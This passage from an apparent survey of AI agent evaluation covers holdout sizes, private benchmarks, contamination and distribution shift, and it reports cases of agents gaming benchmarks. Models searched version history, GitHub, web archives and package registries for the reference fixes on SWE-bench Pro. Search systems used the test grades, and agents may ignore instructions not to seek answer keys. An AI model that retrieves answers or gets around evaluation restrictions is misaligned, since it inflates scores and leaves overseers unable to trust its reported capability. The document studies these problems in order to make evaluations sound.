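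The HarnessCompass holdout comes from the same twelve software projects as the search tasks, so it tests the harness on new bugs in familiar projects. Testing it on unfamiliar projects would require holding out whole projects. One of the twelve, the web framework Django, supplies 231 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Across the full benchmark, the evolved harness solved the equivalent of 46 more tasks than the seed, about 25 of them in Django. The solve rate on the other eleven projects combined also rose, by about 8 percentage points.

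Zhang and colleagues also report held-out scores for intermediate versions of their method:

| Version | Search tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| Rule against task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Also asks the agent where the harness got in its way | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Also merges edits from two separate searches | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The last two versions have the same search score, so the final one scores higher only on the holdout. If the researchers added the merging step because they had seen the held-out score fall, the 450 tasks had become a validation set for the design of the method. Any resulting bias would be small, since picking the best of three equally good versions would raise the winning score by about 2 points on average, or less if chance affects their scores in similar ways. That could explain much of the difference between versions, but not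 the 8.8-point gain over the seed.

### Gains and losses on five benchmarks

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* combined held-out tasks from five benchmarks covering command-line work, software repair, document research, a simulated phone, and banking service. The model edited its own harness after each of five rounds of training tasks. It never ran the 339 held-out tasks during this search, which had no validation set. The search accepted any new version of the harness that passed a few basic checks, such as completing a trial run.

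The study calculated its intervals with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the held-out tasks, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the harnesses on each sample. The interval is the middle 95% of 10,000 such differences.

| Model | Average change from the seed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.3 points | +1.4 to +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.0 points | +1.5 to +8.6 |
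| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.9 points | −2.0 to +6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −9.2 points | −13.8 to −4.8 |

The first two results are decent evidence of real gains, while the third is compatible with a useful gain or a small loss. The loss for GPT-5.6 Luna is the clearest result. Its harness deleted old parts of the conversation to save space, and over several rounds the model cut the amount kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In tasks with a simulated user, the deleted text included the user's requests. The model treated the resulting long runs as useless repetition and cut the history further. Checking against a validation set might have stopped this during the search, but the holdout measured the loss only afterwards.

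These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of held-out tasks but not for random variation between searches. To check that variation, the study repeated the GPT-5.6 Sol search three times. The final averages ranged from 60.2% to 61.0%, so the overall gain did not depend on one lucky search. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more, with a standard deviation of about 5 points on the simulated phone tasks.

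Three of the four models gained between 10 and 18 points on 29 held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark on which Wang and colleagues found no average gain. Part of the difference could be chance, since both samples are small. The seed also matters, because this one didn't limit a command's output length or running time. A single long output could end a task, so an optimiser could gain a lot by fixing such faults.

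### Two extra passes out of 19

A small holdout can reveal a large generalisation gap. *DarwinX* (2026) describes a search on the TerminalWorld benchmark that raised the score on the training tasks used for screening from 50.5% to 100%. The harness was then frozen and run once on 41 unseen tasks. It solved 28 of them, or 68.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 54 to 82%. Even the top of that interval is far below 100%, so the training score was a poor estimate of success on new tasks.

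Measuring a moderate gain is harder. Wahi used a language model to improve the prompts of agents that review contracts and code. The largest test suite had 100 cases, 81 for training and 19 held out. After optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi argues that gains this similar are unlikely to be coincidental, and calls this the only result in the paper that supports a claim of generalisation.

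The percentages make the agreement look more precise than it is. The gains were nine more passes out of 81 and two more out of 19. With only 19 held-out cases, the gain had to be a multiple of 5.3 points, and 10.5 is the multiple closest to 11.1. If the new prompt made no difference and two held-out results changed by chance, both would be improvements one time in four. More than two results could also have changed, some for the worse, and still left a net gain of two. Wahi notes that rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the total by no more than one case, which makes run-to-run noise alone a somewhat less likely explanation. But the prompt could also have helped on those two cases without helping on average.

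The 19 cases were not an untouched holdout either, because the system checked their total score after every round and issued a warning if the training score rose while the held-out score did not. The optimiser had no access to the cases or their score, and only the training score determined whether an edit stayed, so watching the total did not by itself bias the result. But if a person was prepared to stop the search, restart it or choose an earlier prompt after a warning, the held-out cases were partly serving as validation.

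Wahi acknowledges these limits and makes no claims of statistical significance. Most of the other holdouts have only four to eight cases, so a single case changes the score by 12 to 25 points. A set that small may show that an edit has broken the agent, but it can't measure an ordinary improvement. If two prompts disagree on 20% of cases, detecting a 10-point gain with 80% power would take about 150 held-out cases, more than the entire suite contained.

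## How private holdouts are kept, shared and lost

Even a large holdout loses its value if its cases reach the people or models it is meant to test. Benchmark operators use "private" for many arrangements that differ in who can see the cases and who has used the scores.

### Four meanings of "private"

"Private" can mean any of the following:

1. The cases are unpublished, so outsiders can't download them.
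2. The developer improving the agent hasn't seen them.
3. The company that supplies the language model hasn't seen them.
4. Nobody has used their scores to choose or change the agent.

A test set can be private in one sense but not in another. Suppose a software company turns 100 of its old bug reports into test cases. The cases are unpublished, but the engineers tuning the agent may have fixed those bugs themselves. If the agent calls a commercial model, the model's provider also receives the text of every report. The engineers can still keep the set as a statistical holdout by not using the scores until the end, but what they remember of the bugs may influence their changes to the harness.

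OpenAI's *MLE-bench* tests agents on machine-learning tasks from 75 past Kaggle competitions. Kaggle does not release the original test sets, so OpenAI supplies scripts that split each competition's public training data into new training and test sets. Anyone who runs the benchmark has the test answers on their own computer and grades the results themselves. Users often call the new test set private, but its answers stay hidden from the agent only if the developer running the benchmark withholds them.

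### Hidden sets at three benchmarks

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to change real software projects. The table shows how each organization divided its benchmark's cases at release or soon afterwards.

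| Benchmark | Set | Size | Who can see the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Public evaluation | 120 tasks | Anyone |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 120 tasks | ARC Prize, plus providers of the commercial models it tests, who receive the questions |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Private | 120 tasks | ARC Prize; contest entries run without internet access |
| FrontierMath, original problems | Main part | 247 problems | Epoch AI and OpenAI, apart from a few public samples |
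| FrontierMath, original problems | Holdout | 53 problems | Epoch AI keeps the solutions to itself |
| SWE-bench Pro | Public | 731 tasks | Anyone |
| SWE-bench Pro | Held-out | 858 tasks | Scale AI |
| SWE-bench Pro | Commercial | 276 tasks | Scale AI and the companies that own the code |

ARC Prize has a semi-private set because most leading models run only on their providers' servers. ARC Prize has to send the questions to those servers to test the models, so it can't promise that the providers have never seen them. In the contest for the fully private set, entrants submit their programs instead, and the questions stay on the test machine.

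ARC-AGI-3, the later benchmark of interactive games, also has public and hidden sets. The experiment described earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote its own harness, used the 25 public games. A lower score on the hidden games would be evidence of overfitting only if the two sets were equally hard, and, as with the rebuilt ImageNet sets, they may not be.

Most of FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, but OpenAI, whose models are tested on the benchmark, had them. OpenAI paid for the original 300 problems and owns them, and Epoch AI explained in January 2025 that OpenAI also had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI kept the remaining solutions from OpenAI so that it could check whether access inflates OpenAI's scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported results for 48 unpublished problems in the benchmark's hardest tier. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 problems whose solutions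 were withheld from OpenAI and 5 of the other 28. These results give no sign that access helped, but the 20 problems may have been easier, which would hide a benefit.

SWE-bench Pro has two hidden sets, one held-out and one commercial. The held-out tasks come from open-source projects other than those used for the public tasks. These tasks are unpublished, but the underlying code and its later fixes are on the web, so a model may have learned them in training. This is much less likely for the commercial tasks, which come from start-ups' private code. GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the commercial ones. The difference could arise because the model saw the public code in training or because company code is harder for an agent to work with.

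### Cases newer than the model

An operator can also protect a test without keeping it secret, by using cases that did not exist when the model was trained. If the model's training data ended in June and a programmer fixed a bug in September, the model can't have memorised the fix. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) calls refreshed benchmarks the standard response to contamination.

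This protection expires with every new model, so the operator needs cases newer than both models to compare them fairly. Someone has to keep producing those cases, and each batch may be small. With 50 new bugs a month, the 95% margin of error for a harness that passes half of them is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. One month's bugs may also be harder than the next month's, so a rising score doesn't show that the agent has improved. Running the seed and the new harness on the same batch avoids that problem.

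Using test cases newer than a model's training data only ensures that the model hasn't memorized them. The developer can still read September's cases and tune the harness to them. Those cases are then effectively public, and a fair test needs October's. An agent with web access can also look up a fix published last week, whatever its training cutoff.

### Publishing the generator and hiding the seed

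The other alternative is to produce new cases by program. Trashchenkov's benchmark covers 41 families of problems in electrical power engineering, such as calculating fault currents, scheduling generators and finding a broken section of line. It stores no held-out cases. Instead, it publishes a generator for each family, which works as follows:

1. It takes a public case and redraws the numbers in it, using a private random seed.
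2. It checks that the family's reference solver can still solve the new case.
3. It runs the grader on that solution and checks that the solution is feasible.
4. It checks that no small change to the solution would score higher.
5. If any check fails, it draws again.

The seed is the number that determines all the generator's random choices, so the same seed always produces the same cases. Anyone can inspect how the generator builds cases, but only someone who has the seed can produce the actual holdout set.

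One family asks for the current that flows when all three phases of a network short-circuit. In its simplest form, the calculation is

I = c × U / (√3 × Z)

where U is the network's voltage, Z the impedance between the source and the fault, and c a safety factor. Trashchenkov's example uses 10.5 kV, a factor of 1.1 and a base power of 100 MVA, which gives a base current of 5.5 kA. If the impedance is 0.5 of the base value, the fault current is 1.1 × 5.5 / 0.5, or about 12.1 kA. If a new seed changes the impedance to 0.4, the answer becomes 15.1 kA. A harness that stored "12.1" would fail, but one that stored the formula would pass.

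An optimiser can therefore still fit the 41 problem families. It could write a separate solver for each one, and the harness would do equally well on every seed. This is a real improvement for an engineer who needs exactly those calculations, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the agent could choose the right method for a problem outside those families.

An optimiser can fit the grader's simplifications too. About half the graders score decisions on a simplified model of the network, such as a linear approximation of how voltages respond. A harness tuned to the approximation would pass on new seeds, even if its answers would fail in a full simulation. Trashchenkov found that public and held-out scores were broadly consistent across three agents, as expected if the agents had not memorised public answers, but the agents could still have fitted features that both sets share.

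Publishing the generator also makes the secrecy of the hidden cases depend more on the seed. If the seed were a number below a million, someone who had seen one hidden case could run the generator with every possible seed until that case appeared, and then produce the whole set. A long random seed prevents this. The operator should also change the seed between rounds, because agents receive the inputs of each hidden case when they solve it.

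Trashchenkov publishes only summary results for held-out runs, because an agent's solution to a case can reveal the answer. The runner also removes the answer key and the grader's code from each task before the agent starts, because the agent could ignore a written instruction not to look for them.

### Losing the questions to a model provider

A provider that receives the questions doesn't receive the expected answers, but it may be able to work them out, and the agent's output may already contain a correct solution. In a long run, the model also receives file contents and command results, so the provider could end up with most of the test environment.

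Testing a model through its provider's API sends the private questions to the provider. If the provider trains on stored requests, this could inflate the score of its next model. It can't inflate the score of the model being tested, which was finished before the questions arrived. A contract can forbid training on the questions, but outsiders usually can't check compliance. A benchmark operator can avoid the risk with open-weight models by running them on its own machines. For other models, the operator can replace the questions after a few rounds of testing or, like ARC Prize, keep a further set that it never sends to a provider.

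### Answers left in the environment

Sometimes an agent can find the answers while it works. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026), the AI company Poolside reports that the SWE-bench Pro score of one of its models jumped 20% over a weekend of training. The new score, about 64%, would have topped the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. The team suspected a shortcut because the model's scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump.

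Each SWE-bench Pro task restores a software project to its state before a particular fix, but the task environments still contained the project's full version history, including the later commit with the fix. The model had learned to search that history and read the solution. Adams and colleagues found the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench and in the build code for SWE-PolyBench.

Deleting the later history did not stop the behaviour. Agents also tried to download the project from GitHub, and when the team blocked GitHub, they looked in web archives and in package registries, which distribute released software. Later releases contain the fix, so agents can get the answer with `pip download`, an ordinary command for downloading Python packages. The team had trouble blocking GitHub completely because the benchmark needed it to install other software.

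Some searches were harder to judge. For a Terminal-Bench task on path tracing, a method of drawing three-dimensional scenes, the agent found a small published program that had inspired the task but was not its solution. Programmers ordinarily look for earlier work on similar problems, and Adams and colleagues did not think they could simply call this cheating.

Jain, at the coding-tool company Cursor, estimated how much such leaks matter. An auditing agent read the traces of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro and concluded that 63% of its successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. Cursor then sealed the version history and restricted internet access:

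| Agent | Score with access | Score without | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of Opus's original 87 points, but closing the leak lowered its score by only 14. Opus could apparently solve roughly three quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved a fix without looking anything up. The share of runs that use a leak can therefore greatly overstate how much the leak inflates a score. Some of the 14-point drop may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

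Other operators have addressed the same leak in different ways. For SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes moving the real history to a hidden folder, giving the agent a new history with a single commit, and blocking GitHub's addresses. The real history stays on the machine until grading, so an agent that can search the whole disk might still find it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* runs omit the later history and give the agent no network access, which is safer but rules out web search, which agents use in practice. Secrecy also depends on containing the agent, because one that breaks out of its test environment may reach answers it was not given.

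These were mostly public tasks, but the same mistakes would ruin a private holdout, because the agent could still find the answer beside each case even if developers had never seen the cases.

### Submitting many versions and publishing one

A leaderboard can mislead even if no test cases leak. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Users write new questions, so there is no fixed test set to leak, but some companies could test many unreleased versions in private and choose which result to publish. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

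If a company tested 27 equally good versions and published only the highest score, that score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Leaderboard readers can't correct for this selection bias because they don't know about the other 26 versions. The operator of a private holdout can prevent this bias by limiting entries or by publishing every score, including those a developer would prefer to withdraw.

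### A search that used the test grades

MLE-bench gives agents a tool that checks whether a submission has the right format, without revealing its score. Developers also have the full grading program, which returns the score and shows whether the submission would have earned a medal. The benchmark's main result is the share of competitions in which an agent wins a medal.

In February 2026, the developers of LoongFlow, a system that improves programs over many rounds, submitted a result of 62.66% to MLE-Bench. In the discussion under hundredwz's *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (2026), a user called AtrixTang objected that LoongFlow graded each candidate against the test answers and used the score to guide its search. AtrixTang argued that the result therefore measured "search efficiency over a leaked answer key" rather than generalisation.

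The objection is right about what the score means, because LoongFlow's test set had become a validation set. Suppose an agent writes ten programs for a competition, and each has an independent 20% chance of winning a medal through luck on that particular test set. An agent that chooses one without seeing the grades wins a medal 20% of the time, while an agent that sees all ten grades first wins 89% of the time, even though its programs are no better on new data. The gain would be smaller if the programs were related.

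OpenAI's maintainer accepted the submission and later marked both it and another system, Disarray, as having known leakage. The marking relies on developers to report leakage themselves. A critic then complained on the project's GitHub page that the marking punished teams that had been open, while teams that published no code stayed on the main leaderboard.

The same critic alleged that a Baidu system with several entries on the main leaderboard also used test grades. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes the system as a group of AI agents that improve solutions through large-scale evolutionary search. According to the critic, the only MLE-bench evaluator in the team's public code converted each test score into the value that the search optimized, and added a bonus for each medal. The team had said its agent received feedback only from a separate validation set. A rival developer pointed out in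 BenMyoung's *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* that the published code may be older than the newest entry, so the code doesn't settle whether that entry used test grades.

BenMyoung's own submission raised a similar question. The Dalpha team's agent checked its files with the full grading program, sometimes more than 20 times in a competition. The team said that its code discarded the score and told the agent only whether the file was valid. If so, the checks were harmless, but part of the code was unpublished, so nobody outside the team could confirm this.

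*Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused new submissions to MLE-bench by May 2026. It opens with a declaration that the agent received no signals from the test set. Such declarations are useful, but holdouts are better protected when the operator keeps the answers and does the grading. MLE-bench can't fully do this with its current data, because anyone can rebuild the test sets from public files.

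### What secrecy costs

Errors in hidden cases are harder to find because only the operator and a few reviewers can inspect them, so a wrong answer or an impossible task may go unnoticed for years. Because MLE-bench's data were public, its users were able to find four competitions in which files available to the agent revealed the answers. In one of these, a field in the data was enough for perfect predictions.

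Reviewing a benchmark's tasks is also expensive. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, it used AI agents to flag suspicious tasks and then had five experienced software engineers independently review each flagged task. Outsiders can repeat such an audit on the 731 public tasks, but only Scale AI can arrange one for the 858 held-out tasks.

Publishing the cases doesn't guarantee that faults will be fixed quickly either. A user reported the version-history leak in SWE-bench Pro the year before Poolside ran into it. OpenAI postponed its fixes to MLE-bench because changing the tasks would have invalidated existing leaderboard results. But readers of a public benchmark can at least learn about a fault and discount the affected scores.

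An operator can reduce these drawbacks without giving up the holdout by publishing the grading code and a sample of cases, letting independent reviewers inspect the rest, and releasing old cases once it has replaced them. Trashchenkov's published generators go further by letting outsiders produce as many practice cases as they like and check them for faults.

### Saturation and overfitting

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems' scores are too close together to show which system is better, usually because they are near the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that nearly half were saturated and that private ones saturated as fast as public ones. It also found that tests written by experts lasted longer than those written by crowd workers.

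Hiding cases may still prevent overfitting, which is different from saturation. An agent that passes 98% of a test and would pass 98% of new cases has saturated the test without overfitting. If another agent scores 60% but would pass only 40% of new cases, it has severely overfitted to a test that is far from saturated. A private holdout can reveal that 20-point gap, but it can't stop agents from getting better. The study also compares benchmarks that differ in many ways besides privacy, and those differences may have masked an effect of hiding the cases.

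Retrieved and memorised fixes may both have raised scores on SWE-bench Pro. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which had become increasingly contaminated. OpenAI later noted that the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Fixes retrieved at test time may explain part of this rise, but probably only a minor part, because Opus 4.8 Max still scored 73.0% after Cursor closed the routes for retrieving them. Memorised fixes could account for some of the rest.

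### A simulation of private benchmarks

A private test can also measure the wrong thing. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* by simulating a market, so their results don't come from real companies. In the simulation, six model providers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. Each provider has a level of ability in each of six areas, including coding, safety and communication. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these levels plus noise, and customers weight the same areas differently.

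Providers learn from their scores which areas a benchmark rewards, and invest in those areas. The study measures the gap between a provider's benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark. Moving from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap on most of the 13 but widened it on a few.

A simpler example with two areas shows how it can widen. Suppose a provider's ability is 0.9 in coding and 0.5 in communication, and customers value the two equally, so their satisfaction is 0.70. A public benchmark with equal weights also gives 0.70. If the private version happens to put 70% of the weight on coding, the score is

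0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

The benchmark now overstates what customers get by 0.08, although no case has leaked. If the private version gave communication 70% of the weight, the score would be 0.62 and the benchmark would understate what customers get.

In the simulation, making a benchmark private hides the items and also changes the weighting. A holdout drawn at random from the same pool as the public cases would keep the weighting the same on average, so the result is mainly a warning about private sets that operators assemble separately. Dave and colleagues chose the customers' needs and the form of the scores by hand, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses to test on real benchmarks.

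## Shifted test families: measuring transfer to different tasks

A private holdout measures how well an agent handles new cases of the same kind as those it was tuned on. But a team that tuned an agent on Python bugs may also want to run it on Go code, on next year's projects or with a cheaper model. Shifted test families measure how much of the gain from tuning remains after such a change.

### What changes and what stays fixed

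The designer of a shifted test family has to specify what differs from the public cases and what stays the same. The table lists common changes and the features of the public cases that a tuned harness may rely on.

| What changes | Example, with the rest kept the same | What the harness may have relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Newer bugs from the same projects | Fixes that the model has memorised |
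| Programming language | Similar bugs in Go instead of Python | Python's test commands and error messages |
| Tools | The same tasks with a different file editor | One tool's name and output format |
| Environment | The same errands on a redesigned website | Fixed web addresses or button positions |
| Kind of task | Writing new programs instead of repairing old ones | A routine that suits repairs |
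| Underlying model | The same cases with another company's model | Corrections for one model's habits |

The list includes a change of model, even though this creates no new cases, because developers often move a harness to another model, and a gain can disappear when they do.

A lost gain is easier to explain if only one thing about the tasks has changed. If a harness improves results on older Python bugs but not on recent Go bugs, either the language or the date could be responsible. Testing it on recent Python bugs and on older Go bugs would separate the two. In practice several things often change at once, so a combined shift can be a realistic test even though it can't identify the cause of a loss.

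### Out of which distribution?

The term "out-of-distribution" is only meaningful relative to a stated reference distribution. *HarnessCompass* used tasks from SWE-bench Verified as an ordinary holdout. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* searched on five other benchmarks, so SWE-bench Verified counts as out-of-distribution in that paper. Both labels are correct, but one of those five benchmarks was SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks also involve changing existing software projects, so the shift in the second paper is smaller than readers might expect from the label.

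Designers can measure some of the difference between two sets of tasks. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, searched on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. They sorted the tasks into six areas of application and calculated the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets' shares of tasks in each area. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no area in common.

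Product workflows made up 59% of the search tasks but 3% of DeepSWE, while programming and development tools made up 11% of the search tasks and 67% of DeepSWE. Over all six areas, the distance between the two sets was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.13 between two random parts of DeepSWE.

Which benchmark is further from the search tasks depends on how the tasks are categorized. When the researchers sorted them by area of application, DeepSWE was further away than Terminal-Bench, with a distance of 0.70 compared with 0.61. When they sorted the same tasks by the kind of work requested, such as repairing software or configuring a system, DeepSWE was much closer, at 0.47 compared with 0.92. Neither measure accounts for difficulty, so the distance is useful for describing a shift but not for predicting how much of a gain on the search tasks will carry over.

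### Matching the test to the claim

How different the test should be depends on what the developer wants to claim. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of generality and specify what a benchmark should hold out for each. They also checked 17 agent benchmarks for a suitable holdout.

| Level | Example of a claim | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
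|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | Solves US grade-school mathematics problems | New cases from the same distribution | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | Books flights, even after the website changes | Cases from a shifted distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Does any task on the web | Whole kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Browses the web and controls robots | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

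Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though the survey counted planned holdouts. Seven had no holdout and no stated plan for one. The researchers often had to guess which level a benchmark's designers were aiming for. The survey dates from mid-2024, so it may not describe current benchmarks.

"AI Agents That Matter" uses WebArena as its main example, a benchmark with 812 tasks on copies of six websites. When the paper was written, an agent called STeP led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than twice the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for particular tasks. To open a Reddit user's profile, for instance, the agent added "/user/" and the name to the site's address.

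That is a sensible way to build an agent for tasks known in advance, which was the developers' aim. But the procedure fails if the site changes its addresses, and an agent may need dozens of such procedures for one task. If a redesign had a 1% chance of breaking each of 30 procedures, about a quarter of the tasks that need all 30 would fail.

WebArena had no redesigned or unseen sites, so STeP's score could not show how well the agent would perform on either. Kapoor and colleagues expect that its score would have dropped drastically on new websites. That seems likely given how the agent worked, but they didn't test it.

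### From tested families to untested ones

Like a holdout, a shifted family supports conclusions about the distribution it comes from. Forty randomly chosen Go bugs are evidence about Go bugs in general, but they are evidence about bugs in other programming languages only if Go is representative of those languages, which nobody can check with a single family.

With several families, a developer can see how much the gain varies between them. Suppose a team tests its harness against the seed on F families of m cases each. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gain from one family to the next, and d the share of cases on which the two harnesses disagree. If the families are a random sample from the class that the claim covers, the standard error of the average gain is approximately

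√(s²/F + d/(F·m))

The left term comes from the choice of families and the right one from the choice of cases within them. With five families of 40 cases, a spread between families of 8 points and 20% disagreement, this gives

√(0.08²/5 + 0.20/200) = √(0.00128 + 0.00100) ≈ 4.8 points

Adding more cases from the same five families shrinks only the right-hand term, so the standard error can never fall below √0.00128, or about 3.6 points. The team could reach 3.6 points without adding cases by spreading its 200 cases over twenty families, with ten in each.

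If the claim covers only the five tested families, the left term drops out and the standard error is 3.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. For the wider class, the margin is more than 9 points, and it rises to about 13 after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the spread between families from only five.

The formula assumes that designers choose families at random, but they usually pick ones that already have good test cases. Results from Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript are weak evidence of performance on COBOL, which has different tools and less public code for models to learn from. Adding other popular languages would shrink the calculated error without making the sample more representative of COBOL.

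### VERSE: newer tasks in five languages

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested harness search on a new date and new languages. VERSE is an addition to existing search methods that lets the optimiser test an edit before submitting it. The optimiser can run a draft harness on up to three training tasks, replay a recorded failure, or change one step in that failure to see whether the step caused it. A training task counts as fixed only if it passes twice. After each round, the optimiser can also rewrite its own instructions and tools.

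All tasks came from SWE-rebench, a collection of software issues that its maintainers keep adding to.

| Split | Tasks | Date of the tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 110 | January 2025 to February 2026 | Python |
| Validation | 50 | January 2025 to February 2026 | Python |
| Test | 108 | March 2026 | Python |
| Shifted test | 107 | July 2026 | Go, Java, Rust, TypeScript and 20 tasks in Python |

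The researchers call the March test in-distribution because its tasks are in Python, but the tasks are newer than those in the search, so the test already includes a small shift in date.

After each round, the optimiser received its validation accuracy, a count of errors in the harness code, and the identifiers of the validation tasks that its latest edit had fixed or broken. It never saw what those tasks contained, but it could tell from the identifiers which ones each edit had affected, so the validation scores may be too high. The search did not use the two test sets.

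The agent used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and each search ran for six rounds. The seed harness passed 34.0% of the March tasks and 27.4% of the July tasks. The table shows how much the pass rate of the harness chosen on validation differed from the seed's, in percentage points, for four published search methods with and without VERSE. In Meta-Harness, a coding agent reads the code, traces and scores of earlier candidates and then edits the harness. The other three methods also edit the harness after analysing failed runs.

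| Search method | March, alone | March, with VERSE | July, alone | July, with VERSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +5.2 | +8.3 | +1.2 | +10.3 |
| AHE | 0.0 | +1.2 | −1.2 | +2.8 |
| Self-Harness | −4.3 | +0.9 | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| HarnessX | −1.2 | +1.9 | 0.0 | +10.3 |

On the July tasks, Meta-Harness lost most of its gain, while the best VERSE harness kept its full gain of 10.3 points. If the VERSE harness and the seed disagree on 20% of the July runs, the 95% margin of error on that gain is between 5 and 8.5 points, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain all of it.

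However, each figure comes from a single search, and another search with the same method could have produced a much better or worse harness. The published error bars cover only repeated tests of a finished harness. Wang and colleagues point out that VERSE came out ahead in all 16 of their comparisons, which also include the harness from the last round. But the 16 comparisons come from only four pairs of searches. If VERSE made no difference, it would still win all four pairs by chance one time in 16.

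The best row's result is also partly due to luck, because it is the best of four. Averaged over all four methods, the gain with VERSE was 3.1 points in March and 6.5 in July, compared with −0.1 and +0.5 without it. This is promising evidence for VERSE, but confirming it would require repeated searches.

The HarnessX row shows how large the noise is. The search without VERSE found no candidate that beat the seed on validation, so it returned the seed. The −1.2 in March is therefore the difference between two measurements of the same harness.

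Date and language changed together, so the results don't show which change made Meta-Harness lose its gain. Using only the 20 Python tasks from July would keep the language fixed, but they are too few to measure a difference of 4 points. It is also unclear which part of VERSE matters. Letting the optimiser rewrite its own tools raised the chosen harness's score in three of eight comparisons and lowered it in five.

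The study also illustrates a problem with choosing candidates on one distribution for use on another. HarnessX's last harness passed 32.1% of the July tasks, almost 5 percentage points more than the seed, which had been chosen using Python validation tasks. The difference could be noise, but selection on Python tasks can't take into account how well a harness works in Rust.

### The same search method under different shifts

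Other studies show that how well a method transfers depends heavily on the shift. In the table, "similar cases" are held-out cases from the benchmarks used in the search. All changes are in percentage points relative to the seed or, for MemoHarness, the starting harness.

| Search method | What shifted | Change before the shift | Change after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | Newer tasks, five languages | +5.2 on similar cases | +1.2 |
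| Meta-Harness | Other projects and areas of application | +2.0 on search cases | −4.1 |
| Meta-Harness | Tasks with a longer time limit | +4.2 on search cases | +20 |
| GEPA | Tasks with a longer time limit | +8.3 on search cases | −15 |
| RELAI-VCL | Tasks with a longer time limit | +16.7 on search cases | +15 |
| MemoHarness | Six unrelated benchmarks | +8.4 on similar cases | +2.0 |
| Multi-task evolution | Five other benchmarks | +5.0 on similar cases | +12.5 |

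Meta-Harness gained a little in one study, lost ground in another and gained a lot in the third. The studies used different models, seeds and tasks, so their results don't contradict one another, but a claim that a search method "transfers" needs to specify the shift.

**Longer tasks.** The 20-point gain comes from *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* Wang and colleagues searched on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks with a 15-minute limit, then added ten with a 30-minute limit. They published a combined score for all 22 tasks. Subtracting the results for the first 12 gives pass rates on the new tasks of 50% for the seed, 35% for GEPA, 70% for Meta-Harness and 65% for RELAI-VCL, their own company's method.

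The optimisers' edits fit this pattern. GEPA had stored lessons about individual tasks, whereas Meta-Harness had improved how the harness detects the end of a command and handles malformed tool calls. RELAI-VCL, which rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do, had added a general check before the agent finishes. The changes made by Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL could help on almost any terminal task. The scores are weak evidence, because ten tasks with two runs each give a margin of error of more than 20 points.

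**Other projects and applications.** The loss of 4.1 points comes from Xia and colleagues, who ran Meta-Harness for comparison with their own method, TransHarness. They separated the failures that each new harness fixed from the successes that it broke. If the seed passes a share p of the cases, and the new harness fixes a share r of the failures and breaks a share q of the successes, then

gain = (1 − p)·r − p·q

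On DeepSWE, the seed passed 73.2% of runs. Meta-Harness fixed 47% of the failures but broke 23% of the successes, which lowered the pass rate. The seed had almost three times as many successes as failures, so breaking more than about 17% of the successes would outweigh those fixes. TransHarness fixed 49% of the failures and broke only 13% of the successes, for a net gain of 3.2 points.

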